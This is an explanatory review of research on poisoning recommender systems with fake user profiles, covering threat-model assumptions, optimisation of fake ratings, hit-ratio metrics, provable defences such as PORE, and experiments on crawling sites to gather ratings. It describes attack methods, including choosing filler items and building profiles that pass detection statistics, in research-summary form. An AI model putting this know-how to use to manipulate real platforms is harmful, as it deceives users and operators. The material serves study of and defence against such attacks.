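# How realistic are the assumptions in research on poisoning recommender systems with fake profiles?

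## How fake-profile attacks are studied and what the studies assume

A recommender system picks a short list of items, such as films, songs, products or restaurants, for each user of a website or app whose catalogue is too large to browse. Many such systems use collaborative filtering, which compares what one user has rated, clicked or bought with what other users have, and recommends items accordingly. Anyone who can open an account can therefore add to the data the system learns from, and a seller with a product to promote has a reason to open many accounts. The attacker registers accounts, gives them an invented history of ratings or clicks, and waits for the system to train on it. Researchers call this data poisoning, or "shilling" in older work.

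Since about 2016, researchers have treated the design of fake profiles as an optimisation problem for a computer to solve. Most of their studies assume that the attacker knows every rating on the platform, and often the recommendation algorithm as well, and controls fake accounts equal to between 1 and 5 percent of the real ones. How far the reported success rates apply to a real platform depends on whether a real attacker has this knowledge and this many accounts.

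### What a recommender learns from

The raw material is the rating matrix, a table with one row per user and one column per item. A very small one might look like this, with dashes where a user has not rated a film:

| | Thriller 1 | Thriller 2 | Romance | Film Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 5 | – | 1 | – |
| Cara | 1 | 1 | 5 | – |

Matrix factorization, a standard way of predicting missing ratings, represents each user and each item as a short list of numbers (a vector). It predicts a rating by multiplying the user's and item's vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. With two numbers per vector, Ana and Ben might both be (2, 0), Cara (0, 2) and Thriller 2 (2, 0.5), so the predicted rating for Ben and Thriller 2 is 2 × 2 + 0 × 0.5 = 4. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, used 64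 numbers per vector. Training searches for the vectors that minimise Σ(r − x·y)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²), where r is a rating a user gave, x and y are the vectors of that user and item, and λ is the weight of a penalty that keeps the numbers small. After training, the system recommends to each user the K items with the highest predicted ratings among those the user has not rated.

Many platforms have few stated ratings and rely on implicit feedback such as clicks, views and purchases. The matrix holds a 1 where a user has interacted with an item and a 0 everywhere else. *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (Tang, Wen and Wang, 2020) uses this kind of data because it is much more common in real systems. Newer recommenders replace or supplement the simple multiplication with a neural network, but their input is the same matrix. *Data Poisoning Attacks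 to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Huang, Mu and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack on a model of this type.

### Fake profiles and how researchers measure them

A fake profile is an account that the attacker controls, together with the interactions it adds to the table. It contains the target item, which the attacker wants the system to recommend more often, usually with the highest possible rating. It also contains filler items, which make the account look ordinary and steer the model. (An attacker can also try to push an item down, but most studies leave this aside, since promoting its competitors has that effect.)

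In the small matrix, the choice of fillers determines which users' predictions a fake profile changes. Suppose the target is Film Z, which only Ana has rated, with a 2. The model predicts a 2 for Ben too, because his vector is the same as hers. An attacker then adds one fake profile that gives Thriller 1 a 5, Thriller 2 a 4 and Film Z a 5. Its two fillers place it next to Ana and Ben, so Film Z now has two ratings from users with that taste, a 2 and a 5. If the other vectors don't change and the penalty is negligible, the prediction for Ben rises to the average, 3.5. A fake profile with Cara's ratings as fillers would have left Ben's prediction at 2, however high it rated Film Z.

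The prediction shift is the change in the target's predicted rating, here 1.5 points for Ben. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reported a similar measure, the target's average rating at different numbers of fake profiles. But a prediction can shift without changing what anybody sees. At 3.5, Film Z still ranks below Thriller 2 for Ben, so a site that shows him one film will show Thriller 2. Later papers have therefore mostly used the hit ratio at K (HR@K), the share of evaluated real users whose top K recommendations contain the target. An HR@10 of 0.01 among 943 users means about nine of them have the target in their top ten.

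Even this measure varies from paper to paper. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2018), in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, calculated it over all real users. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, counted only users who had not yet interacted with the target item. In their main experiments, Tang and colleagues promoted five items at once and scored a hit if any of them appeared in the top 50 recommendations. This makes a hit more likely than with one item and a list of ten.

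Two more numbers describe the attacker's budget. Attack size is the number of fake profiles, usually given as a percentage of the number of real users. Profile size is the number of interactions in one fake profile. Some authors count only the filler items, so the target item adds one to their figure. Researchers typically cap profile size because real users rate few items and an account with thousands of ratings would stand out.

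### The attacker's problem as two nested optimisations

Write X for the real rating matrix and X′ for the rows that the attacker adds. Tang and colleagues state the problem in two parts, one inside the other:

- **Outer problem:** choose X′ to minimise L_adv(R(θ\*)).
- **Inner problem:** θ\* is the value of θ that minimises L_train(X, θ) + L_train(X′, θ).

θ stands for everything the model learns (in matrix factorization, all the vectors), and L_train is the error that training reduces. R(θ\*) is the set of predictions that the trained model makes for real users. The adversarial loss L_adv is small when those predictions favour the target item. A common choice for L_adv turns each user's predictions into shares that add up to one and penalises a low share for the target. The inner problem is ordinary training on real and fake rows together, since the platform cannot tell them apart. The attacker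 solves the outer problem and has to anticipate the result of that training. Further constraints limit the attacker's budget to at most m fake profiles, each with at most n fillers and only ratings that the site allows.

There are too many possible versions of X′ to try them all. With click data, 100 fake profiles and 300 items, the dimensions of a toy example in the same paper, there are 2 to the power of 30,000 candidates. Researchers instead allow fractional ratings temporarily and calculate how a small change in each fake rating would alter the adversarial loss. They adjust the ratings to improve the attack, retrain and repeat, then convert the result into legal ratings. The calculation is difficult because a fake rating affects real users' predictions through training, so the attacker has to trace its effect back through the training run. An exact trace needs the model's state at every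 step, so the memory and time required grow with the number of steps. In their experiments on real data, Tang and colleagues traced back through only the last 10 percent of the steps.

Others take different shortcuts. In their 2018 paper, Fang and colleagues built one fake profile at a time and used the optimised numbers only to choose the fillers. They drew the fillers' ratings at random from a distribution fitted to real users' ratings of the same items. Huang and colleagues judged it too slow to retrain a deep network for every small adjustment, so they trained a model to imitate a recommender that the attack had already compromised and used its predictions to guide their choice of fillers.

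To solve the problem as written, an attacker needs the following:

- X, the complete rating matrix, in the state it will have when the platform next trains its model.
- The form of the model and of L_train, down to settings such as the length of the vectors and the weight of the penalty.

An attacker who has both can compute R, the predictions for real users, without seeing any of those predictions on the site. The formula also assumes that all of X′ enters training, so that every fake account survives until then and counts as much as a real one. The attacker cannot guarantee this, however much they know.

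An attacker without access to the platform's model can privately train a substitute recommender, called a surrogate model, on whatever ratings are available. The attacker designs fake profiles on the surrogate and hopes they will transfer, meaning that they also work on the victim model, the one the platform trains. Papers call an attack white-box if the attacker fully knows the model and data, grey-box if the attacker knows them in part, and black-box if the model is unknown. These labels mostly describe knowledge of the model, so a black-box attacker can still have the platform's entire rating matrix. In the 2018 paper by Fang and colleagues, the grey-box attacker doesn't know one parameter of the algorithm and the black-box attacker doesn't know the algorithm, but both have the ratings. The grey-box attacker of Huang and colleagues has all the training data and is wrong only about the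 number of layers in a neural network.

### The standard experiment

Almost all of this research takes place offline, on a copy of old data, and the procedure varies little between papers.

1. **Take a public dataset.** MovieLens, a family of film-rating datasets, is the most familiar; others come from Amazon, Yelp, the music site Last.fm and Gowalla, a service on which people checked in at places they visited. The popular MovieLens 100K has 943 users, 1,682 films and 100,000 ratings.
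2. **Filter it.** Users and items with very little data make recommendations unstable, so researchers often drop them. Tang and colleagues removed every user and venue with fewer than 15 check-ins from Gowalla, which left about 13,100 users and 14,000 venues. Huang and colleagues required at least ten interactions per user and per artist on Last.fm, and went from 1,892 users and 17,632 artists to 701 users and 1,594 artists.
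3. **Pick target items.** Many papers draw ten at random. Some add a second group of unpopular items, on the reasoning that a new or obscure product is what an attacker would want to promote. In the 2018 paper by Fang and colleagues "unpopular" means five ratings at most.
4. **Craft the fake profiles** on the true model or a surrogate, up to the chosen attack size. On the filtered Gowalla data 1 percent came to 131 profiles; on MovieLens 100K it is nine.
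5. **Add them to the real data and retrain the victim model from scratch.** Training involves chance, so careful authors do this several times. Tang and colleagues averaged four runs, and Huang and colleagues trained their model 30 times because its recommendations were unstable.
6. **Measure HR@K for the target** and compare it with the figure without an attack and with the figures for simpler attacks of the same size.

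Some studies filter out suspected fake profiles before retraining the recommender. Fang and colleagues, in both of their papers, and Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell fake profiles from real ones by their rating patterns, deleted the accounts it flagged and measured again. Nobody registers an account on a live site in these experiments, and no new ratings from real users arrive during the attack.

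### From hand-made profiles to computed ones

The first attacks were rules of thumb. According to Tang and colleagues, Lam and Riedl (2004) gave the target a high rating and a random set of other items average ratings, and Burke and colleagues (2005) replaced the random items with popular ones so that each fake profile would resemble more real users. Researchers still use variants of these rules, called random, average and bandwagon attacks, as baselines for newer methods. In 2016, Li and colleagues moved the field to optimisation, with an attacker who knows the algorithm and its parameters and computes the fake ratings for two kinds of matrix factorization. Similar attacks followed in 2018 for recommenders that use random walks through a graph of users and items, and in 2021 for neural networks. Yang and colleagues later generated written reviews to accompany the fake ratings.

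Researchers have relaxed their assumptions about the attacker's knowledge of the model more than about knowledge of the data. Yang and colleagues compared 14 attacks, including their own, using the least demanding variant where a paper had several. By their count, only one attack requires the model's parameters and three require its architecture. Ten require the full rating matrix, three require part of it, and one requires only lists of recommended items. The count of ten is rough. It includes the random and bandwagon attacks, which use summary statistics such as average ratings and popularity. It also includes the attack by Huang and colleagues, although they also tested it with 30 percent of the ratings.

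The table shows what six of the papers assume about the attacker. Li and colleagues treat the attack size as a variable and the cap on ratings per profile as a free parameter. Yang and colleagues define both limits in their threat model but give no numbers there.

| Paper | Ratings known | Model known | Attack size | Profile size | Dataset and number of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, 2016 | All | Algorithm and parameters | Variable share of real users | Up to a free limit B | MovieLens, 138,000; a subset of 1,000 for the slower method |
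| Fang and colleagues, 2018 | All | Algorithm and parameter; also tested without either | 0.5–5%, by default 3% | 10 fillers plus target | MovieLens 100K, 943; Amazon Instant Video, 5,073 |
| Fang and colleagues, 2020 | All; also tested with a subset | Algorithm and parameters; also tested with vector length unknown | 0.3–5%, by default 3% | 20 fillers plus target | Amazon Digital Music, 8,844; Yelp, 11,534 |
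| Tang and colleagues, 2020 | All | Not required; surrogate used | 1% | No limit stated | Gowalla, about 13,100 after filtering |
| Huang and colleagues, 2021 | All; also tested with a part | Architecture and settings; also tested with the number of layers unknown | 0.5–5%, by default 1% | 30 fillers plus target by default | MovieLens 100K, 943; MovieLens 1M, 6,040; Last.fm, 701 after filtering |
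| Yang and colleagues, 2025 | A part | No | Limited, no figure in the threat model | A few items, no figure in the threat model | Several real-world datasets |

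## Three views of the strong assumptions

Researchers disagree about what a platform can learn from an attack that requires access to every rating and one fake account for every hundred real ones. Some defend these assumptions as worst-case analysis, since a very strong attacker shows how badly a recommender could fail. Others think that nobody could mount such an attack on a large platform, so its success on a copy of MovieLens is misleading. Still others think the literature understates the danger, because the published attacks are weaker or use more resources than they need to. These researchers rarely debate the question openly, and most state their position in a sentence or two before building an attack or a defence.

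### The worst-case argument

The case for a fully informed attacker comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a nineteenth-century cryptographer, held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key. Security engineers have generalised this into the rule that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. Li and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle as the reason for their threat model. They concede that complete knowledge "seems extreme" but argue that it allows "a robust assessment of the vulnerability" of recommenders to highly motivated attackers. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

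1. A platform should not rely on attackers' ignorance of its algorithm.
2. Knowledge of the algorithm and its settings leaks.
3. Attackers can obtain the ratings.
4. A defender needs an upper bound on the harm, and the fully informed attacker provides it. Anyone with extra information can ignore it, so an attacker who knows less and has the same accounts can't do better.

Read strictly, Kerckhoffs's principle justifies assuming that an attacker knows the model, but not that the attacker knows the rating matrix. The principle allows a system's key to stay secret, and although a recommender has no key, a platform could in principle keep real users' ratings secret. Assuming that the attacker knows the ratings therefore requires a separate factual claim. Fang and colleagues made one in 2018, writing that the matrix is "usually publicly available" and that an attacker can collect it. They cite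 no survey of platforms for this. They add that an attacker could also work from a partial matrix covering some of the users and items.

Li and colleagues say it is "not difficult" for attackers to find out the algorithm or even its parameters, and mention insiders as one route, but they give no example of a leak. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on attacks against machine learning, describes one from another field, facial recognition. A data leak at Clearview AI exposed the company's model to outsiders, who could then run it on their own machines without limit. This one case shows that such leaks happen, but not how often, and a leaked model would not necessarily come with up-to-date ratings.

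Li and colleagues assume an attacker who knows everything and can try to raise the system's prediction error for everybody, change the predicted ratings of chosen items, or pursue a weighted mixture of the two. One mixture rewards promoting an item and penalises any other disturbance, so that the attack leaves little trace. They computed fake ratings by two methods. The first chose each profile's items at random and optimised only the ratings. It produced the largest prediction errors, but a simple statistical test distinguished the profiles' choice of items from that of real users (p < 0.05). The second method also rewarded resemblance to real users. It was slightly less effective, but the same test could not distinguish its profiles from real ones (p > 0.7). Even an attacker who knows everything therefore gives up some effectiveness to avoid detection, at least against a defender with one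 basic test.

These results do not establish the upper bound that the fourth premise requires. Li and colleagues call their solutions near-optimal, but the set of permitted profiles is too irregular for an exact search, so one of their methods fixes the items at random. Fang and colleagues say that an exact solution to their own version of the problem is computationally intractable. Researchers who find an attack that reaches 6 percent of users have proved that the worst case is at least 6 percent, but a better attack might reach 20 percent.

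An upper bound requires a proof that covers every possible set of fake profiles. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, provide one for a recommender of their own design. Their attacker sees all real ratings, knows the algorithm and its parameters, and can give any ratings to any number of items from each fake account. The only limit is the number of fake accounts, e. The defence works as follows:

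1. Draw many random samples of users from the rating matrix, each with the same small number of rows.
2. Train a separate recommender on each sample, with any ordinary algorithm.
3. For each user, count how often these recommenders pick each item, and recommend the N items with the most votes.

Many of the samples contain no fake profile, so the attack does not affect the recommenders trained on them. Jia and colleagues use the vote shares to calculate a number r for each real user, such that at least r of the N items the user would have received without an attack stay on the list under any attack with up to e fake accounts. They tested the design on three MovieLens datasets and report that, without an attack, its recommendations were about as good as those of one recommender trained on the whole matrix.

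The strength of the guarantee depends heavily on e, the number of fake profiles. With nine fake profiles added to the 943 real users of MovieLens 100K, a random sample of 50 rows contains no fakes about 61 percent of the time. With 47 fake profiles, an attack size of 5 percent, that falls to about 8 percent. A platform using this defence doesn't need to know what the attacker knows, but it still has to estimate how many accounts the attacker can control.

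The guarantee also fits poorly because Jia and colleagues state it for attacks that aim to degrade recommendations in general, while most attacks in this literature promote a single item. If r is 7 and N is 10, three places on the list may change, and a seller needs only one. The proof rules out a promoted item appearing on a user's list only where r equals N. It also applies only to recommenders built in this way, so it does not limit the harm the same profiles could do to an ordinary one.

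### The objection that the attack is impracticable

Critics of the strong assumptions mostly dispute the premise that the attacker knows the ratings. Yan, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Spattack*, write that Li and colleagues (2016) and Fang and colleagues (2018) assumed the attacker had the complete history of interactions, and that Fang and colleagues (2020) assumed the attacker had a substantial part of it. They call such assumptions "often unrealistic in practical deployment settings", where the data are usually sparse, distributed or private.

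The remark comes from an appendix on related work, and Yan and colleagues didn't measure any platform to support it. They study federated recommenders, where each user's history stays on the user's device and only model updates go to a central server. Even the operator doesn't hold the rating matrix, so the criticism is clearly right for these systems, though less clearly so for a shop that publishes every customer's reviews. Aiolli and colleagues, who studied an attacker who could only crawl a site's public pages, also doubt that the attack is feasible on large platforms.

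Designers of attacks sometimes concede that a strong assumption may not hold, then try to show that this matters little. Huang and colleagues admit that full access to the data "does not always hold in practice". When they gave their attacker only 30 percent of the ratings, the hit ratio for random targets fell from 0.0099 to 0.0092, still above the 0.0069 of the best simpler attack. In 2020, Fang and colleagues found that access made a clearer difference to their attack, which improved as the attacker saw more ratings. Their attacker saw the most relevant ratings first, because they built the visible part of the data outward from the target item, starting with the users who had rated it. A real attacker might have to use whatever ratings the site displays.

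Similar complaints come from the wider field of machine-learning security. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry and compared their answers with the threat models of the six most studied kinds of attack. They found all six relevant to practice but concluded that research is "often too generous with the attacker". For poisoning, they objected to the share of the training data that attackers are assumed to be able to alter. They gave the example of a company whose attacker can reach 1 percent of the data, which is less than most academic attacks require.

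Recommenders differ from most of the systems in that survey because anyone with an account, on a shopping site for example, can add to the training data. Outsiders may have no such access to a factory's fault detector. The objection about the share of the data still applies, since 1 percent of a large platform's users is a great many accounts.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the complaint in its most general form. It argues that "actual attackers use simple tactics" and that practitioners have therefore given little priority to defences against optimised attacks. Most optimised attacks rely on gradients, which record how small changes to an input would alter a model's output. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved gradients. They then obtained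 data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing pages, which imitate genuine sites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system was uncertain about some 9,000 pages. The great majority were unlike its training data, and in a small subset of the rest the researchers found tricks that had been known for decades.

They also observe that a deployed model is one part of a larger system. At Facebook, for example, an attacker has to get past several layers of spam checks, the first of which are meant to stop large-scale attacks. The usual poisoning experiment instead adds every fake profile to the training data and tests only the model.

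Apruzzese and colleagues also expect a real attacker to choose the cheapest method that achieves the goal. They examined 88 papers on attacks and defences from the leading security conferences of 2019 to 2021 and found that only three gave a cost in dollars and none counted human labour. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. But the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the query count left out the time each team had spent. Both teams relied on their own expertise in phishing.

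This evidence is suggestive, but none of it concerns recommenders. The attackers in the phishing cases disguise an input to get it past a trained model, whereas a poisoner changes the data from which the model learns. An incident database also can't list attacks that nobody noticed. In their presentation, the researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." They also say that the findings of the papers they examined remain significant.

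If the economic argument does carry over to recommenders, manipulators may ignore optimised attacks because crude ones already serve them well, which would hardly reassure a platform. On the Amazon Instant Video data, Fang and colleagues compared their optimised attack with fake profiles whose filler items were chosen at random. At an attack size of 5 percent, the random profiles put the target in the top ten of 26.9 percent of users, compared with 29.7 percent for the optimised ones. A seller who gets that much from crude profiles has little reason to compute better ones. On MovieLens 100K, optimisation made a larger relative difference, raising the share from 0.5 percent to 1.7 percent.

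### The argument that published attacks understate the danger

Li and colleagues brought optimisation to the field partly because they thought hand-made attacks gave a false sense of security. They argued that a defender who tests only against random fake ratings may seriously underestimate a capable attacker. Later authors have made the same criticism of optimised attacks. The shortcuts that Fang and colleagues took in 2018, such as optimising a smoother stand-in for the hit ratio, may each have weakened their attack. Tang and colleagues gave this as a motive for their 2020 paper, writing that most earlier attacks had not solved the nested optimisation precisely and so did less harm than they could have.

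In the same passage, Tang and colleagues fault earlier work for assuming that attackers have perfect knowledge. So they think this work overstates what attackers know and understates what an attacker with that knowledge could do.

A different argument starts from what an attacker needs. *IndirectAD* (2025) accepts that an attacker cannot control 1 percent of a large platform's users, a point some people use to play down the threat, and aims to succeed with far fewer accounts. It does this by promoting its target through another item that is easier to recommend. Yang and colleagues, whose attacker also needs less information than most, argue that poor fake review text limited earlier attacks, and they use a language model to improve it. Some attacks may not need accounts at all because, as Fang and colleagues note, certain recommenders learn which items people view together and count visits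 from unregistered visitors too.

Yan and colleagues also belong here, although they criticize other people's assumptions. Their attack promotes an item to a chosen subgroup, the users who have interacted with every item on a short list, such as a set of medical products that mainly older people buy. On MovieLens 1M, an attacker controlling 0.1 percent of accounts (about six) got the item into the top five recommendations of every user in the subgroup who had not already interacted with it, and of 3.8 percent of the other users. Averaging the hit ratio over all users would make such an attack look minor.

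The perfect score is less impressive because the subgroup in that experiment, on MovieLens 100K, consisted of seven people. The attacker also has powers that a fake customer of an ordinary shop lacks. In a federated system, every participant receives the current model in each round of training and returns an update, which a malicious participant can alter at will.

Research on attacks that need fewer accounts or less information is more relevant to practical danger, because more people could carry out such attacks, provided that they work outside the laboratory. A more precise optimisation that still needs every rating raises the estimate of worst-case damage, but it doesn't help a seller who can't get the ratings.

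### How an upper bound can be valid and still a poor forecast

The three views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Write V(k, m) for the highest hit ratio that anyone could reach with knowledge k and m fake accounts. Let h be the hit ratio that a published attack achieved with full knowledge and m accounts. Let p be the hit ratio of a real manipulator with partial knowledge k′ and m′ accounts, where m′ is no larger than m. Since an attacker can always ignore information and leave accounts idle,

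- h ≤ V(full, m)
- p ≤ V(k′, m′) ≤ V(full, m)

Neither line determines whether h or p is larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best possible attack using 1 percent of accounts would reach 20 percent of users, and a published attack reaches 6 percent. Actual manipulators, who have few accounts and use crude profiles, reach 0.5 percent. A defender who wants to be safe against anyone with 1 percent of accounts should plan for 20 percent. In this example, critics are right that 6 percent is a bad forecast of what manipulators do, but it also understates what an attack of that size could do, which supports those who think the literature understates the danger.

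Whether worst-case or likely attacks matter more depends on the decision being made. An operator whose recommender could do great harm if somebody took control of it might pay for a defence that holds in the worst case. An operator with a fixed budget for fighting fraud needs to know which attacks are likely. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge, because these attackers are more common.

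The inequalities hold only for the attacks V describes, in which fake accounts add rows to the rating matrix. A proven bound on fake ratings would therefore not cover persuasive review text or visits by unregistered users.

Averaging takes the published figures further from the worst case. Fang and colleagues report the mean over ten target items, and the easiest of the ten to promote must have done at least as well as the mean. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a related objection to research on poisoning aimed at particular test cases. They argue that average success over randomly selected targets obscures worst-case effectiveness, and they would judge attacks on the cases that are hardest to poison. That is a demanding test of an attack's power, but a platform worried about its weakest point would look for the items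 that are easiest to promote.

Most of the reported hit ratios are therefore one method's average results under conditions that favour the attacker, not upper bounds or forecasts.

### The questions of fact that divide them

The remaining disagreements are about how platforms and manipulators behave, and evidence could settle them:

- **Access to ratings.** Can an outsider collect most of a large platform's rating matrix? Fang and colleagues took this for granted in 2018, and Yan and colleagues deny it.
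- **Knowledge of the model.** How much does an attack lose when the attacker designs it on a surrogate that differs from the platform's recommender? If the loss is small, secrecy protects a platform very little.
- **Size of the budget.** How many accounts does 1 percent amount to on a real platform, and can an attack succeed with a much smaller share?
- **Cost and survival of accounts.** What does a usable fake account cost, and how many are still active when the platform trains its model? The economic objection depends on the answer.
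- **Timing.** Can the attacker add enough ratings before the next training run, and do they still have an effect once real users have added new ones?
- **Measurement.** Do small, filtered datasets and generous definitions of a hit inflate the published success rates by more than imprecise optimisation lowers them?
- **Actual behaviour.** What do people who manipulate recommendations for money do today, and do they keep to simple methods because these are enough or because better ones are out of reach?

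## Whether an attacker can obtain the ratings

An outsider can copy much of the rating matrix only if the recommender learns from ratings that the site displays, and copying them takes more work on larger sites. Most large platforms also learn from purchases, clicks or viewing, which they keep private. But at least one deployed system, the Community Notes programme on the social network X, publishes nearly everything its model learns from.

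### Public reviews, private behaviour and old datasets

Amazon shows customers' reviews and star ratings on its product pages, and each reviewer has a page listing their other public reviews. *On the Feasibility of Crawling-based Attacks against Recommender Systems*, by Aiolli, Conti and colleagues, uses Amazon as an example of a site that a crawler, a program that visits pages automatically, could copy. Booking.com shows the number of reviews beside each hotel in its search results, so a crawler can find the hotels with the most ratings before opening their pages.

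Linden, Smith and York, who worked on Amazon's recommender, explained in 2003 that it matched the items a customer had bought or rated with similar items. A customer who buys a kettle without reviewing it therefore adds an entry to Amazon's matrix that outsiders can't see. Unreviewed hotel stays are hidden in the same way.

Netflix and YouTube base their recommendations mainly on what people watch. YouTube displays a video's total views but not who watched it, and Netflix does not show its members what other members have watched or how they rated it. Crawling every page of either service would therefore not recover individual users' viewing histories, which form the rows of the matrix.

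Old research datasets are easy to obtain, but they describe a platform's past. Netflix once released about 100 million ratings by 480,000 members for a public contest, the Netflix Prize, and researchers still use them. An attacker could train a surrogate model on these ratings or on MovieLens, but neither dataset contains what today's Netflix members watch. (How quickly an attacker's data go out of date depends on how often the platform retrains.)

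These distinctions explain how Fang and colleagues could write in 2018 that rating matrices are usually public, while Aiolli and colleagues write that easy access to the full matrix is "never the case" in practice. Fang and colleagues' claim is plausible for a review site but wrong for a video service. Aiolli and colleagues' claim is too strong for small sites. Their own datasets included FilmTrust, which came from a crawl of an entire film-rating website in June 2011, and BookCrossing, which came from a four-week crawl of a book-sharing community in 2004.

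### What a limited crawl yields

Copying a large site is harder. According to Aiolli and colleagues, sites respond to suspected crawlers with tests that are easy for people and hard for programs, then with temporary blocks and permanent bans. The researchers concluded that a complete crawl of a large site can be expensive or even infeasible. They simulated a crawler that could visit only a few pages, using seven public datasets and treating each user and each item as one web page. They did not measure how hard it is to crawl a live site.

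In the simulation, an item's page reveals everyone who rated it and a user's page reveals everything that user rated. The crawler starts at the target item and has to decide which page to open next. Aiolli and colleagues compared these rules:

- **Random:** open any page that the crawler has found but not visited. In a second version, the crawler first tosses a coin to choose between users and items.
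- **Breadth-first:** open pages in the order in which the crawler found them, so that it finishes with the target's immediate surroundings before moving outward.
- **Backlink:** open the page with the most links to pages already visited.
- **Backlink++:** open the page with the most ratings in total, using the counts that sites such as Booking.com display. This was the researchers' own addition.

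The random rules performed poorly, and breadth-first usually covered little of the data. On the small datasets, the two backlink rules almost always uncovered more than 60 percent of the graph of users and items after visiting between 1 and 10 percent of the pages. They did well because ratings are concentrated on popular items, so one visit to a popular film's page can reveal thousands of ratings. In the simulation, visiting the page of each of the 17,770 films once would expose all 100 million ratings in the Netflix data. A real site spreads a popular item's reviews over many pages, so an attacker would need to make far more requests.

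To test whether such data are enough for an attack, Aiolli and colleagues stopped the crawler after 0.5 percent of the pages, built fake profiles from what it had collected, and added them to a nearest-neighbour recommender, which based each prediction on the 40 most similar users or items. The target came from the second most popular fifth of the items. Attack size and profile size were both 5 percent. On MovieLens 1M that means 302 fake profiles with about 185 ratings each, if profile size is a percentage of the number of films.

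The researchers tried five hand-made attacks. Four are variants of the random, average and bandwagon attacks, with filler ratings close to either the site's overall average or each item's average. The fifth, the sampling attack, copies the histories of real users and adds a top rating for the target.

| Dataset | Users | Items | Share of matrix filled | Pages in a 0.5% crawl | Attacks built on crawled data |
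|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 1,507 | 2,071 | 1.13% | 18 | Worked, except after a random crawl |
| BookCrossing | 1,891 | 17,631 | 0.28% | 98 | Failed, as they did with complete data |
| MovieLens 100K | 943 | 1,639 | 6.47% | 13 | Not reported |
| MovieLens 1M | 6,040 | 3,691 | 4.49% | 49 | Generally weaker than with complete data |
| Goodreads | 18,891 | 25,475 | 0.29% | 222 | Failed |
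| MovieLens 20M | 138,493 | 26,164 | 0.55% | 823 | Failed |
| Netflix Prize | 480,188 | 17,770 | 1.18% | 2,490 | Failed |

On the three datasets with detailed results (FilmTrust, BookCrossing and MovieLens 1M), the attacks consistently raised the target's predicted rating by about one point. Except on FilmTrust, this was usually too little to put the target in a user's top ten. Aiolli and colleagues attribute the exception to FilmTrust's small size, density and rating distribution. Density can't be the main reason, since the Netflix matrix is slightly denser.

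They also checked whether two standard statistics would expose the fake profiles. One measures how much a user's ratings differ from other people's, and the other measures how much the ratings of filler items vary around the average. They counted a profile as detected if either statistic differed significantly from its average over the real users.

| Dataset | First four attacks, complete data | First four attacks, crawled data | Sampling attack, complete data | Sampling attack, crawled data |
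|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 98–100% detected | 84–100% | 10% | 6–8% |
| FilmTrust | 100% | 5–100% | 8% | 2–3% |
| BookCrossing | 100% | 0–32% | 7% | 0% |

Profiles built from averages stood out on MovieLens 1M and, in all but a few cases, on FilmTrust, while copies of real users rarely did. A crawl is therefore more useful to an attacker than a list of average ratings, because it provides whole histories to imitate. However, the test was easy to pass, and the paper does not report how many real users the test would have flagged by mistake.

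In a last experiment, Aiolli and colleagues measured how much a competitor could learn about a site by crawling it. They chose a user or an item, listed its most similar neighbours using the complete data, and counted how many also appeared on the list computed from a crawl. With crawls covering 0.01 to 1 percent of the pages, the overlap reached 65 percent on a mid-sized dataset and 90 percent on a small one. These were the best results, each averaged over five users or items. On MovieLens 1M, crawls of 0.1 percent of the pages recovered less than 10 percent of a user's neighbours.

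Breadth-first crawling did well here, even though it found little of the data overall, because a crawler that starts from one user soon reaches people with the same tastes. Similarly, an attacker who wants to promote one item may need only the ratings around it.

### Whether missing ratings caused the failures

Aiolli and colleagues conclude that crawled data can help a competitor but will not be enough for a successful attack in practice. Several features of the experiment limit how widely that conclusion applies.

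On BookCrossing the attacks failed even with the complete matrix, so missing ratings can't have caused the failure. This dataset may also be mislabelled Last.fm data. Its reported size, 1,891 users and 17,631 items, is one user and one item short of the unfiltered Last.fm data that Huang and colleagues used. Its users average 49 ratings each with very little variation, which would be odd for people rating books. If the data are mislabelled, they record what people listened to, and the result is weak evidence about a book site.

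For the larger datasets, the paper states that the attacks failed with crawled data and gives no hit ratios for an attacker with complete data. Only MovieLens 1M and FilmTrust therefore allow a comparison between crawled and complete data, and on those datasets the attacks generally did better with complete data.

The crawls were also very short. Half a percent of MovieLens 1M is 49 pages, which someone could read by hand in an afternoon. Aiolli and colleagues defend the limit by saying that a real attacker would cover an even smaller share of a site, which is probably true of the largest ones. But on a site with 10 million users and items, half a percent is 50,000 pages, which is a large project, so the same percentage can't represent a realistic attacker on both small and large sites.

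Four of the five attacks hardly use individual ratings. They need the overall average, the averages of particular items and a list of popular items, and many shops display these on every product page. An attacker could copy the averages instead of estimating them from 49 pages, so the experiment put these attacks at a disadvantage they might not face on a real site. It also did not try the optimised attacks that make the fullest use of individual ratings, and it tested only one type of recommender, although an attack that fails on one type may work on another.

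In 2020, Fang and colleagues tested an optimised attack, including a version in which the attacker has only some of the ratings. The attacker uses the available ratings to find the 400 real users whose ratings most affect the predictions for the target item, and to design fake profiles intended to put that item into those users' top ten recommendations.

This attacker is assumed to see the ratings nearest the target first. A breadth-first crawl would collect them in the same order on a site whose reviews link to reviewers' pages, which makes the assumption more plausible. On a large site, though, the attacker would still have to stop before collecting every rating.

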